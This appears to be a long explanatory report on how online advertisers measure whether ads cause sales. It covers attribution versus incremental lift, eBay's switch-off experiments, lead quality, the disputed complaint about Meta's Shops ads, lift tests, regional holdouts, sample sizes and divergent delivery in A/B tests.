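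An advertiser who relies on ROAS will move money from Y to X. If each dollar keeps earning the same return, shifting $5,000 raises the revenue credited to the ads from $80,000 to $90,000 but cuts the revenue they caused from $34,000 to $27,000.

A stricter target stopped the lamp seller's unprofitable sales, but it hurts this shop. With a target of 4, X keeps running and Y shuts down. If the shop keeps half of each sale before advertising costs, X was losing $5,000 and Y was making $2,000.

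An owner moving budgets by hand from the same dashboard would make the same mistake. But the optimizer can make it separately in every auction, and can do so out of the owner's sight. Performance Max and Advantage+ can reach both groups of customers within one campaign, which would then show a respectable average ROAS of 4.

Xu and colleagues tested the alternative on Yahoo's demand-side platform, a system that buys ad space at auction for advertisers. They randomly split users into three equal groups. The first group saw no ads from the five participating advertisers. For the second group, the system bid in proportion to p₁, which was standard practice. For the third, it bid in proportion to its estimate of the lift. Both bidding methods had the same budget for one week, and the researchers counted all actions, such as purchases, over three weeks. Subtracting the first group's total from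 that of either other group gives the number of actions the ads caused in that group.

| Advertiser | Actions credited to each bidder | Caused by the standard bidder | Caused by the lift bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

The credited numbers match because advertisers paid a fixed price per credited action and both bidders spent their whole budget. For the fourth advertiser, two bidders with identical reports differed almost fivefold in what they achieved. The third advertiser's differences are small enough to be chance, since even the group without ads produced 1,438 actions, but the differences for the fourth and fifth advertisers are much too large to be chance.

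The table also shows that attribution can understate the effect of ads. For two of the five advertisers, the standard bidder caused more actions than it was credited with, partly because credit stopped when the budget ran out, while actions were counted for another two weeks. So an advertiser can't correct the reported figure just by subtracting a customary percentage. The experiment is more than ten years old and involved neither Google nor Meta, so it can't show how large the gap is in their systems today.

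Crediting only the last ad is even more misleading when an advertiser runs both kinds of bidder at once. According to the survey *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), the lift bidder brings in more conversions, but the standard bidder gets credit for more of them. An advertiser who compared the two by credited conversions would therefore drop the one that brought in more.

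### What happened when eBay switched off its ads

The best-known measurement of this gap dates from 2012, when eBay's own staff and software still chose its keywords and bids. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a series of experiments in which the company stopped advertising in some places and tracked its traffic and sales.

eBay's simplest test concerned searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 it stopped buying ads on these searches on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. About 99.5 percent of the lost ad clicks came through the free link in the ordinary search results instead. Most people who type "ebay" have already decided to visit the site, and they click whichever link to it comes first.

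For searches without the name, eBay switched off its Google ads in about 30 percent of the United States' television market regions for 60 days and compared sales there with sales in similar regions where the ads kept running. The ads raised sales by less than 1 percent, an effect too small to tell from zero. Blake and colleagues put the short-term return at a loss of 63 cents on each dollar spent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 3 cents to a loss of $1.24. (A loss of more than a dollar would mean that the ads reduced sales, which the data couldn't rule out.)

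A conventional statistical analysis of eBay's spending and sales, even with adjustments for region and date, gave an estimated return of more than 1,600 percent. eBay paid by the click, so it spent most when and where the most people were already shopping. The estimate therefore included sales that the ads had not caused.

The average combined customers who responded differently. New and infrequent users bought more because of the ads, but frequent users, who accounted for most of the spending, did not. eBay had something like campaigns X and Y running within the same keywords.

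In 2012 a bid on a keyword was much the same whether the searcher used eBay every week or had never heard of it. A current optimizer can distinguish between these searchers, which would help considerably if its goal were to maximize the lift from advertising. If its goal is to maximize purchases, however, it may bid more for the weekly customer, who is more likely to buy. Better prediction could therefore make eBay's problem worse, though no experiment in the eBay series tested this.

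eBay's results don't show that the boot shop's ads are worthless. eBay could stop paying for ads on searches for its name because its free link appeared below the ad. When somebody searches for "waterproof hiking boots", the shop's free link may be several pages down, and without an ad the customer goes elsewhere. Even on searches for the shop's own name, a competitor may buy the ad position the shop gives up. New customers were the group that responded to eBay's ads, but nearly all Americans had heard of eBay by 2012. Nearly everyone who sees the boot shop's ad is new to the shop. A 60-day test also misses customers who buy later and years of repeat purchases.

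The eBay result applies more widely as a lesson in how to measure advertising returns. Despite having excellent data, eBay estimated that its ads were enormously profitable when they were losing money, and it discovered the error only by switching them off.

### Forms that lead to no sale

A company that installs heat pumps can't sell one through a web page, so it counts a completed enquiry form as the conversion. It closes the sale weeks later by telephone or at the customer's house, where the platform can't track it.

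Suppose the company sets a target of $30 per form. On most websites that show its ads, 2 clicks in 100 produce a form, and half of the forms come from homeowners who could buy a heat pump. On one site, a script clicks on ads and fills in whatever forms it finds, producing 10 forms per 100 clicks. If the optimizer bids $30 times the chance of a form, it offers 60 cents for a click on an ordinary site and $3 for a click from the script.

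The higher bid wins more auctions on the bad site, so that site supplies more of the forms in the next round of training data. The model may also raise its predictions for similar sites. Meanwhile, the average cost per form stays on target or falls. The software is working correctly, because it has learned which clicks produce forms, as the company asked.

This can happen without a script. Tenants who can't change their heating, students collecting information and people who expect a free gift may fill in forms more readily than a homeowner about to spend thousands of dollars.

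Evidence on how often this happens is much weaker than the evidence on attribution. In *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You* (2026), Osmundson lists lead quality among the things advertisers should protect when they use AI Max, which shows that people in the trade worry about the problem but not how common it is. PPC Land cites an advertising agency's 2024 warning that a large portion of an Advantage+ campaign's impressions and clicks might come from people over 64. It also describes ads for brands aimed at women of 22 to 35 reaching men and older people, and blames older users' readiness to click. But the agency's warning isn't a measurement, and clicks that never lead to a purchase don't help a campaign that optimizes for purchases. The arithmetic makes the problem likely wherever the counted action is easy to perform, but how much money it costs advertisers is unknown.

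Advertisers can fix most of this problem themselves by counting something closer to the sale. Google and Meta both accept reports of what happened after someone submitted a form. The heat pump company stores each click's identifier, and when a salesperson confirms that the enquirer owns a suitable house, the company sends the identifier back marked as a qualified lead. If the optimizer counts only qualified leads, a click has a 1 in 100 chance of converting on the ordinary sites and no chance on the bad one. With a target of $60 per qualified lead, the bid on ordinary sites is still 60 cents, while the bid on the bad site falls toward zero as its clicks produce no qualified leads.

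The closer the counted event is to the sale, the fewer examples the optimizer has to learn from. Suppose the company gets 100 forms a week, of which 50 are qualified leads and 5 become installations. PPC Land gives 50 conversions a week as a recommended minimum for Advantage+, so qualified leads would just meet that minimum and installations would fall far short. The company can instead assign a value to each lead. If an installation makes $2,000 in profit before advertising costs, the average qualified lead is worth $200, because one in ten becomes an installation. The company might assign a higher value to a lead from a large house than to one from a small flat.

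People supply these values, which introduces another kind of error. A salesperson may record a lead as poor because the person had already hired a competitor by the time the office called back a week later. The optimizer then lowers its bids for similar people, even though the office was at fault. The values also arrive late, since a click in January may lead to a sale that doesn't close until March.

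Even when the leads are better, the ad may not have caused them. If a homeowner has already chosen the company, then searches for its name and clicks on its ad, that homeowner is an excellent lead, and the ad gets full credit for a customer it didn't bring in.

### Revenue, profit and returns

Online shops can usually report the revenue from each sale automatically, so revenue is easier to optimize than profit. Suppose the boot shop also sells a discounted jacket for $200 that leaves only $20 of profit before advertising, against $40 on a $100 pair of boots. If a jacket click and a boot click each have a 3 percent chance of producing a sale, the jacket click is worth $6 in revenue and 60 cents in profit, while the boot click is worth $3 in revenue and $1.20 in profit. An optimizer pursuing revenue bids twice as much for the jacket click as for the boot click, when it should bid half as much.

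The shop can fix this by sending profit instead of revenue as the conversion value. Break-even is then a return of 1 for every product, so the owner no longer needs separate targets for boots and jackets. Sales that took little ad spend can still offset sales that took a lot, because the target remains an average. PPC Land reports that Meta has been developing tools to optimize for profit margin instead of purchase size.

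Returned goods cause a similar error after the sale. If a customer orders a $100 pair of boots in three sizes and sends two pairs back, the order counts as $300 of revenue, but the shop keeps only $100 and pays the postage on the returns. Taking a flat 20 percent off all reported revenue would bring the total closer to the truth, but it wouldn't change how customers rank against each other. To change whom the optimizer bids for, the shop has to correct individual orders soon enough for the corrections to reach the model.

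Sending profits to the platform also reveals what each sale is worth, which the distrustful advertiser in Mehta and Perlroth's model would rather hide. The shop can partly hide this by multiplying every profit figure and the target by the same undisclosed number. The bids don't change, because they depend on the ratio between the values and the target. The platform still learns which customers are worth more, but it needs that information to bid properly.

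### The complaint about Meta's Shops ads

In both previous cases the advertiser decides what to send. A former Meta product manager, Samujjal Purkayastha, alleged that Meta itself had counted the wrong revenue. He had worked on Shops ads, which lead to product pages inside Facebook and Instagram where customers could pay without leaving the app. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, and he brought a whistleblowing claim to an employment tribunal in London. The trade magazine Adweek reported its contents that August.

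According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Meta included shipping fees and taxes, which merchants don't keep, in the revenue it used to calculate ROAS for Shops ads. Purkayastha said he noticed the practice in 2022 and raised it repeatedly with senior managers. He also said that Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that it had inflated the ROAS of these ads by 17 to 19 percent. Meta's dashboard did not disclose the method. AdExchanger's *Meta's Latest Whistleblower Report* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, Meta excluded taxes and fees when calculating ROAS for its other ads, as Google and Amazon did for theirs.

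If the allegation is true, a boot shop could have lost money on ads that seemed to break even. With $40 of profit on a $100 pair, the shop needs a ROAS of 2.5 to break even. If a reported ROAS of 2.5 was 18 percent too high, the true figure was about 2.1, and the shop lost roughly $150 on every $1,000 it spent on ads.

A shop that knew about the inflation could have set a higher target to allow for it, but comparing Shops ads with ordinary Meta ads would have been harder. An ordinary ad with a ROAS of 4 is better than a Shops ad with a true ROAS of 3.6, but adding 18 percent makes the Shops ad's ROAS appear to be about 4.2. According to the complaint, internal reports showed 70 to 80 percent of Shops ads outperforming standard ads, against a benchmark of 60 percent, but the advantage disappeared when shipping and tax were excluded. The complaint also says that Meta raised Shops ads' bids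 in its auctions by as much as 100 percent so that the ads would appear more often.

The inflation would also vary by order. A $6 delivery charge adds 30 percent to a $20 pair of socks but 3 percent to a $200 jacket. If Meta's bidding used the same gross values as its reports, the optimizer would have favored small orders and places with high taxes. The published accounts of the complaint describe the reported figures but not the values used in bidding.

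Meta says that it is defending the case, that claims about the integrity of its advertising practices "are without merit" and that it has full confidence in its performance review processes. Its statement, printed in full in Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'*, doesn't address whether Shops ads counted shipping and tax.

The tribunal has settled very little. On 20 August 2025 it refused to order Meta to reinstate Purkayastha while the case continued. *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025) dismisses the application in a single sentence and gives no reasons. An applicant for this kind of interim relief has to show that the claim is likely to succeed, so the refusal is a setback for Purkayastha, but it isn't a finding about how Meta calculated ROAS. *Ex-Meta Worker Can't Keep Job During Whistleblowing Claim* (Dourou, 2025) confirms that the claim itself was still to be decided.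 In September 2026 PPC Land still described the allegations as publicly unresolved.

So far, the only source for the figure of 17 to 19 percent is a former employee in a dispute with Meta, though he names an internal review that a court could request. By August 2025, Meta was ending in-app payment on Facebook and Instagram and sending buyers to merchants' own websites, so the complaint is mainly about past results.

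### What only the platform can repair

A merchant who doubted the Shops figures could compare the revenue Meta credited to the ads with its own order records, but might not have been able to change what Meta counted. Andrew Hughes, founder of the consultancy Louder, told Mumbrella that purchase values for these ads came through a direct connection with shop software such as Shopify, and that advertisers might not be able to configure them. When an ordinary ad leads to the shop's own website, the shop sends the purchase value and can leave out shipping and tax.

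Advertisers have only rough ways to avoid paying for sales that would have happened anyway. They can exclude searches for their own name from a campaign, or assign a higher value to a first purchase than to a repeat one. Meta's older shopping campaigns also let them cap the share of the budget that went to existing customers. PPC Land reports that the structure that replaced those campaigns has no equivalent. The cap was imprecise, since some existing customers need a reminder and some new ones would have bought anyway, but it limited spending on existing customers, where eBay had wasted most of its money.

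Bidding on the lift itself requires an estimate of p₀ for each person, and the company that shows the ads holds the data for that. Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* how the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent built a system that does this. They trained separate models to predict purchases by people who had seen an ad zero times, once, twice and so on, and took the difference between consecutive predictions as the effect of one more ad.

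Past campaigns had aimed their ads at likely buyers, so people who saw many ads differed from people who saw none. To correct for this, Moriwaki and colleagues weighted each past record by one divided by the probability that such a person would have seen that number of ads. Someone who was unlikely to see an ad but saw one therefore counts for more. The correction works only if the data include whatever made some people more likely to see the ads. In a live campaign, the corrected system had the lowest cost per incremental action of the versions they compared.

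Even a company able to do this may have a reason not to. In the example with two people, the intermediary pays $3.50 to show either person an ad and collects $100 for each credited purchase. It can expect to collect $4 from the loyal customer and $2 from the person the ad might persuade, so it would profit from the first ad and lose money on the second. To address this, Moriwaki and colleagues multiplied the lift by the chance of a click, so that an intermediary paid by the click would still earn its fee.

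Xu and colleagues proposed changing the credit instead. The ad would get (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the credit for each purchase, which is 25 percent for the loyal customer and 95 percent for the persuadable one. A bidder paid this way would have an incentive to pursue the persuadable customer, offering $1.90 for that person and $1 for the loyal one. But someone has to estimate p₀, and Moriwaki and colleagues point out that the parties may not agree on it.

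Meta now offers advertisers a similar option, called "incremental" attribution, in place of the standard kind. It changes both how Meta delivers ads and how it credits conversions, according to Meta's documentation, quoted by Social Media Today. Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting* reports that advertisers in Meta's tests saw an average improvement of more than 20 percent in incremental conversions. Loomer, who trains advertisers to use Meta's system, wasn't sure how much better the setting would be than optimizing for purchases that follow a click.

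When the setting was rolling out, Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details* described it as available for campaigns that maximize the number of conversions. On that description, the boot shop could have told Meta to look for purchases that the ads caused or to weigh each purchase by its profit, but not both in the same campaign.

Estimates of how many credited conversions the ads actually caused vary widely. The agency Seer Interactive tried Meta's setting on $1 million of advertising and estimated that 13 percent of conversions would have happened without the ads, which would mean that standard attribution overstates their effect only slightly. PPC Land mentions a test, without naming who ran it, in which Advantage+ caused just 17 percent of the conversions that Meta credited to it. The two figures may come from very different businesses. Meta's setting also relies on Meta's own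 model to estimate which purchases the ads caused, so a low share of non-incremental conversions is weaker evidence when it comes from the setting than when it comes from an experiment that withholds the ads.

Google's help page *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* tells advertisers who want to optimize for incremental results to talk to their account manager, and says that most advertisers run one or two lift studies a year. Such a study gives the boot shop an average for the whole campaign. If it shows that 15 of every 40 credited sales were incremental, the owner can raise the target to allow for the other 25, but the optimizer still cannot identify which customers would have bought without the ads.

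## How advertisers tested whether the ads worked

The boot shop's owner can see 40 sales credited to the ads but has to estimate how many of those customers would have bought anyway. Every method of checking a campaign is a way to estimate that number. The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Who decides which people go without ads | Who counts the sales | What the platform could influence |
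|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the dashboard | Nobody | The platform, by its attribution rule | Delivery, the rule and the count |
| Switching the ads off | The advertiser, by choosing the dates | The advertiser | Very little during the pause |
| Statistical model | Nobody; the model tries to adjust for differences | The advertiser, or the platform if the model uses data on individuals | Who saw the ads, and the data on spending and viewing |
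| Platform lift test | The platform, at random | The platform, from purchases the advertiser's site reports | Assignment, delivery, count and calculation |
| Regional holdout | The advertiser or an outside firm | The advertiser, from its own orders | Delivery where the ads still run |

A lift test is often more precise than a regional holdout, so an advertiser who trusts the platform's count might swap the last two rows.

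### Estimates without a random control group

A dashboard that uses ordinary attribution doesn't estimate what sales would have been without the ads. The simplest way to estimate this is to turn the ads off and watch sales. But if the boot shop does this in January, after a busy December, sales will fall whether or not the ads were working. Sales also vary by chance. A shop that averages 60 pairs a month from all sources can expect anything from about 45 to 75 in a given month, so losing all 15 sales that the ads caused would barely stand out. eBay avoided the seasonal problem by comparing regions.

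A marketing mix model uses years of sales records instead. An analyst fits an equation relating weekly sales to spending on each kind of advertising, prices, the season and the state of the economy. *Case Studies in Advertising*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that firms advertise most in their best markets and peak seasons. The model, like eBay's own analysis, can therefore count sales that would have happened anyway as effects of the ads.

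Autobidding can create the same bias even if the owner plans nothing, because the optimizer bids more, and spends more if the budget allows, in the weeks when boots were going to sell well anyway.

Other models compare individuals who saw an ad with similar individuals who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this approach on 663 randomized experiments that US advertisers had run on Facebook in 2019 and 2020. They set the control groups aside, estimated each ad's effect from the remaining data, and compared their estimates with the experiments' results.

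The researchers tried two methods, matching and double machine learning. In matching, a model estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad, and the analyst compares viewers with non-viewers who had nearly the same chance. Double machine learning also predicts whether each person will buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how that person would respond to the ad.

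| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

(Lift here is the percentage by which the ads raised the number of people who took the action.)

For purchases and other final steps, the better method's median was almost five times the experimental one. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs a new auction each time to choose who sees an ad, using details it doesn't keep, and advertisers and outside analysts have even less data. The study's sample is limited to large experiments by advertisers who chose to run them, and it provides little direct evidence about marketing mix models, which use weekly totals instead of data on individuals.

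Small differences between viewers and non-viewers can badly distort estimates of an ad's return because a profitable ad needs to persuade very few people. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 of profit per sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the optimizer picks viewers whose chance of buying was already one in 6,000 higher than non-viewers', an ad that persuades no one will appear to break even.

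### How a platform withholds ads at random

Meta's lift test, Conversion Lift, randomly divides the advertiser's audience into a test group and a control group. The boot shop's ad enters auctions for both. If it wins the auction for someone in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up instead, so that person sees the ad they would have seen if the shop hadn't been advertising.

A piece of code on the shop's website, called a pixel, reports purchases to Meta, which adds them up for each group. Suppose 900,000 people in the test group buy 4,600 pairs and 100,000 people in the control group buy 450. At the control group's rate, the test group would have bought about 4,050 pairs without ads, so the ads caused about 550. The attribution rule doesn't affect this estimate, because Meta counts every reported purchase in both groups, whether or not it followed an ad.

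Not everyone in the test group sees an ad; in the median experiment that Gordon and colleagues studied, 77 percent did. Meta compares everybody for whom the ad entered an auction, which is fair but includes people the ad never reached. Google compares only the people who saw the ad with the people in the control group who would have seen it, according to a simulated auction. Leaving out the others removes some of the noise.

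The random division seems to work as Meta describes. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the test and control groups in 3,204 lift tests on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers with which Meta's ad system represents each user. About 5 percent of the differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which is about what chance alone would produce. Four of the five authors worked for Meta, one of them part-time. An outsider couldn't have run the check because Meta doesn't show advertisers most of these characteristics.

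An experiment can divide people into groups correctly and still miscount the results. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug in its experiment system had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures for about a year. Gordon and colleagues say in a footnote that the bug didn't affect them because they had taken their data from an earlier point in Facebook's system, but advertisers had only the reported figures.

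The pixel also misses purchases made in physical stores or by people who have refused tracking. If it misses the same share in both groups, the percentage lift is still right but the number of extra sales is too low. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of a large retailer in which 93 percent of the extra purchases from online ads took place in stores.

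### Holding out whole regions

A regional holdout can include those store purchases. The advertiser, or a firm it hires, turns ads off in some regions and compares total sales there with sales elsewhere, so the platform doesn't need to know who bought anything.

Regions differ in size, weather and taste, so the tester usually builds a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other regions whose past sales closely tracked those of the test region. Suppose the boot shop's weekly sales in Ohio have long matched 0.6 times its sales in Michigan plus 0.2 times its sales in Indiana. During the test, the shop turns off its ads in Ohio. It sells 500 pairs in Michigan and 400 in Indiana, which predicts 380 for Ohio, but it sells only 340 there. The ads would have brought in about 40 more pairs, or $4,000. If they normally cost $2,000 there, the iROAS is 2, below the 2.5 the shop needs to break even.

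SegmentStream's *Incrementality Testing*, a guide from a company that sells these tests, says marketers who run tests by hand commonly make the mistake of comparing raw sales between regions without adjusting them. It also warns that ads shown before the holdout can affect sales during it. EMARKETER's *FAQ on incrementality* reports that Haus, another testing company, ran regional experiments on TikTok campaigns that averaged 21 days.

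When an advertiser removes a region, it has to cut its budget in proportion. Otherwise the optimizer will spend the money meant for Ohio in Michigan and Indiana, and the comparison will measure the effect of an unusually heavy campaign. The other weakness is the small number of regions. A lift test can divide millions of people, but the United States has only about 210 television markets, and a new competitor or a warm October in two or three of them can hide a modest effect.

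### Why a test needs so many people

Most people who see a retailer's ad buy nothing during the test, and a few spend hundreds of dollars. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) studied 25 online experiments by large US retailers and financial firms, covering $2.8 million of advertising in total. The paper's 2013 version gives typical figures for the retailers. The average person spent $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely spending varied) of $75. The ads cost 14 cents a person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale, a 25 percent return requires an extra 35 cents of sales per person.

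The number of people a test needs in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the ad does nothing. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a standard deviation of $75 and an effect of $0.35, n is about 720,000 per group, or 1.44 million people in all.

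That assumes groups of equal size. Advertisers dislike withholding ads from half their audience, and the median Facebook experiment withheld them from 10 percent. With a 90/10 split, the same test needs about 4 million people.

Even then, the test settles only the easy question of whether the ads had any effect. This retailer needs 28 extra cents per person to break even, and a 25 percent return would take 35 cents. Telling those two outcomes apart means detecting a difference of 7 cents. Because that is a fifth of 35 cents, it takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million in each group.

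The experiments were often too small to measure returns precisely. According to the 2013 version, ten of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Only three could distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10 percent return from breaking even. The median confidence interval, the range of returns consistent with the data, was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50 percent loss and a 50 percent gain.

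Small tests also tend to overstate the effect when they find one. With 100,000 people in each group, an estimate must reach about 66 cents to be statistically significant, but the true effect is 35 cents. Most tests of this size find no significant effect, and those that do report nearly double the true effect or more. A sales presentation or case study that includes only the successful tests will therefore overstate how well the ads worked, even if every test was honest.

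Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. The boot shop has a different problem because it makes so few sales. Suppose it divides its audience in half, spends its $1,000 a month on one half, and sells 40 pairs there and 25 in the other. Sales are 60 percent higher with the ads, compared with 5 percent for the successful campaign in the retail example. But the gap of 15 sales has a standard error of about 8 (the square root of 40 + 25), so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31.

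The shop needs 25 extra sales to cover $1,000 of ads. After one month, the owner can't rule out either that the ads did nothing or that they made money. After five months at the same rate, the interval would be about 40 to 110 extra sales, below the 125 the shop would need. The owner would then have good evidence that the ads weren't paying for themselves, unless the new customers came back to buy more.

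Neither test finds the best amount to spend. Like the lamp shop's dashboard, a lift test gives only an average return. Measuring the marginal return takes an even larger test, because sales usually differ less between two spending levels than between ads and no ads.

### What a platform learns by pooling

A platform can combine thousands of tests that are too small to be useful separately. For *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) ran a one-week experiment on Meta in autumn 2021 with more than 70,000 advertisers. In each campaign, they set aside 5 percent of the audience and budget and withheld the ads from a tenth of the people in that group. They did the same with another 5 percent, but had the optimizer optimize for clicks instead of purchases.

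Most of these experiments were too small to be conclusive on their own. Across all of them, the median cost per incremental customer was $38.16, with a tenth of campaigns below $5.86 and a tenth above $241.95. When the optimizer was set to maximize clicks, the median rose to $49.93.

The boot shop keeps $40 on a pair before advertising, so at the median cost per incremental customer it would make less than $2 on a new customer's first purchase. The typical advertiser may do worse, because the main analysis left out campaigns that were unlikely to reach the 50 conversions a week Meta recommends, and 63 percent of campaigns fell short. Wernerfelt and colleagues report that the cost per incremental customer rises when those campaigns are included.

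Tadelis and colleagues used a similar method on more than 700,000 campaigns by over 200,000 US advertisers. On average, a dollar of ads on Facebook and Instagram brought in $3.31 of extra revenue. At that rate, a shop makes money on ads only if it keeps more than about 30 cents of each sales dollar. Because the figure is an average across advertisers, the boot shop can use it as an estimate before testing but not as a substitute for its own test.

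More experienced advertisers had returns 22 to 122 percent higher, depending on how Tadelis and colleagues measured experience. The difference appeared only among advertisers who kept updating their campaigns, which the researchers interpret as a sign that advertisers learn. But they randomized who saw the ads, not how much experience each advertiser had, so returns may have been higher because businesses with good products stayed on Meta longer.

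A platform can also use past experiments to predict the results of untested campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, treated each of 2,226 Meta experiments as one example. Their model used features such as budget, industry, click rate and the number of purchases after a click to predict the incremental conversions per dollar that each experiment had measured.

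The model explained 88 percent of the variation in that figure on campaigns it hadn't seen, while the usual count of purchases within seven days of a click explained 19 percent. The gap was narrower for simple decisions about whether a campaign had beaten a required return. Decisions based on the model differed from those based on the experiments in 8 to 12 percent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 percent for the click count.

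The model explained 37 percent of the variation when trained on 50 experiments and 72 percent when trained on 400. Very few advertisers could run 400. Accuracy also fell sharply when the model predicted results for a year missing from its training data, so a platform has to keep running new experiments.

Gordon and colleagues say that Amazon uses a version of their model and that Meta developed a similar one for its incremental attribution setting. A boot shop that chooses this setting therefore gets a prediction based largely on other companies' experiments.

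### When the two ads reach different people

An A/B test compares two ads with each other instead of comparing an ad with no ad. Meta randomly decides which of the two ads each person is eligible to see, and the optimizer then chooses, separately for each ad, which of the eligible people to show it to. Researchers call the resulting difference in audiences divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine a landscaper deciding whether to present the business as decorative or sustainable. One ad shows attractive gardens and the other stresses saving water. To see how the test can mislead, suppose the optimizer is set to maximize clicks (the figures here are invented). Home décor fans click on the decorative ad, so the optimizer shows it to them more often and they make up 80 percent of its viewers, while nature lovers make up 80 percent of the water-saving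 ad's viewers.

| Enquiries per 1,000 viewers | Décor fans | Nature lovers | All viewers, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative ad | 20 | 50 | 26 |
| Water-saving ad | 10 | 40 | 34 |

The decorative ad works better on both kinds of people, but the water-saving ad wins because it reached more of the people who were likely to enquire after seeing either ad. The landscaper sees only the last column. Braun and Schwartz measure the imbalance by dividing the odds that a viewer of one ad is of a given type by the corresponding odds for the other ad. Here that gives (80/20) ÷ (20/80) = 16, while a balanced test would give 1.

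They found a milder imbalance in recruitment ads they ran for the City of Detroit in 2018. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. Sex was one of the few characteristics Facebook reported, so they couldn't tell how much the audiences differed in other ways. Each ad had its own control group, so its measured lift is valid for the people it reached. But comparing the two lifts mixes the effect of the ads with the differences between their audiences.

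Burtch and colleagues could examine the hidden characteristics of audiences in 46,912 A/B tests in which both ads had the same settings for goal, audience, budget and bid. When the ads were optimized for conversions, 14.4 percent of the differences between the two groups who saw them were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. When the goal was general awareness, 5 percent were. In the lift tests, the share was 0.16 percent.

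An advertiser can reduce the problem by taking decisions away from the optimizer. Burtch and colleagues recommend setting Meta to reach as many people as possible, choosing the placements by hand, showing each person the ad about once, and keeping everything but the ad identical. They found no significant imbalance in the tests that met their strictest conditions, but only three of the 181,890 tests they started with did. They added 17 older tests and one of their own, and still caution that no set-up guarantees balance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field study of how the comments under an ad affect behaviour, followed much of this advice.

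The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Burtch and colleagues say divergent delivery is intentional and shows advertisers how each ad would perform in normal use. Braun and Schwartz, in a summary in the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), say they object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, not to using the tests.

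If the boot shop only wants to know which of two ads to keep running on Meta, the difference in audiences does little harm, because the optimizer will keep choosing audiences the same way. But the difference matters if the owner wants to use the winning message on a poster. More seriously for the shop, A/B tests count only the conversions Meta attributes to each ad, so the winner may be the ad that the optimizer showed to more people who were going to buy anyway.

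Fixed placements make the test cleaner, but they also mean that the campaign doesn't count as Advantage+. The test therefore compares the ads under conditions that an Advantage+ advertiser won't use afterwards.

### What a test costs, and who runs one

Conversion Lift itself is free. Meta bears the small loss from showing the runner-up ad to the control group, and the advertiser gives up any sales its own ad would have made there. The main obstacle to testing has been the amount of advertising required. In November 2025, Google announced in *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* that an experiment that might once have cost more than $100,000 could now run for $5,000, and that improved methods were giving conclusive results up to 50 percent more often.

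In the retail example, reaching 720,000 people at 14 cents each costs about $101,000, which is close to Google's old figure. With $5,000, the same retailer would reach about 36,000 people. Even with a control group of equal size, it would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting a campaign that earned 25 percent. Better statistical methods can improve those odds, but they are unlikely to make up for reaching one-twentieth as many people.

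The boot shop would benefit more, because its five-month test also costs $5,000 and its ads affect sales enough for a test of that size to be informative. The lower minimum is therefore more useful to small businesses whose customers mostly wouldn't have found them without ads than to well-known brands like eBay.

Google also lets advertisers choose the confidence level for their test results. A lower level makes more tests look conclusive, but more of those conclusions will be wrong.

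Estimates of how many advertisers run such tests differ greatly. Wernerfelt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a small fraction of Meta's advertisers had ever used its tool for running them. According to a 2026 guide from the marketing firm Digital Applied, 52 percent of US marketers use incrementality testing. MediaPost's *AI Wants To Fix Media Measurement, Advertisers Cautiously Optimistic* describes an industry survey in which 39 percent of teams combined incrementality tests with attribution and marketing mix models. Up to 75 percent of marketers said these tools fell short on rigour, speed, trust or efficiency.

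Much of the gap probably arises because the sources cover different groups. IAB's *State of Data 2026* (2026) surveyed 430 people who work in ad buying. The Wernerfelt experiment recruited advertisers through a notice for which about four million accounts, many of them small businesses, were eligible. Testing could be routine among large companies but rare among advertisers overall. "Using" incrementality tests could also mean running one test a year or testing every major campaign.

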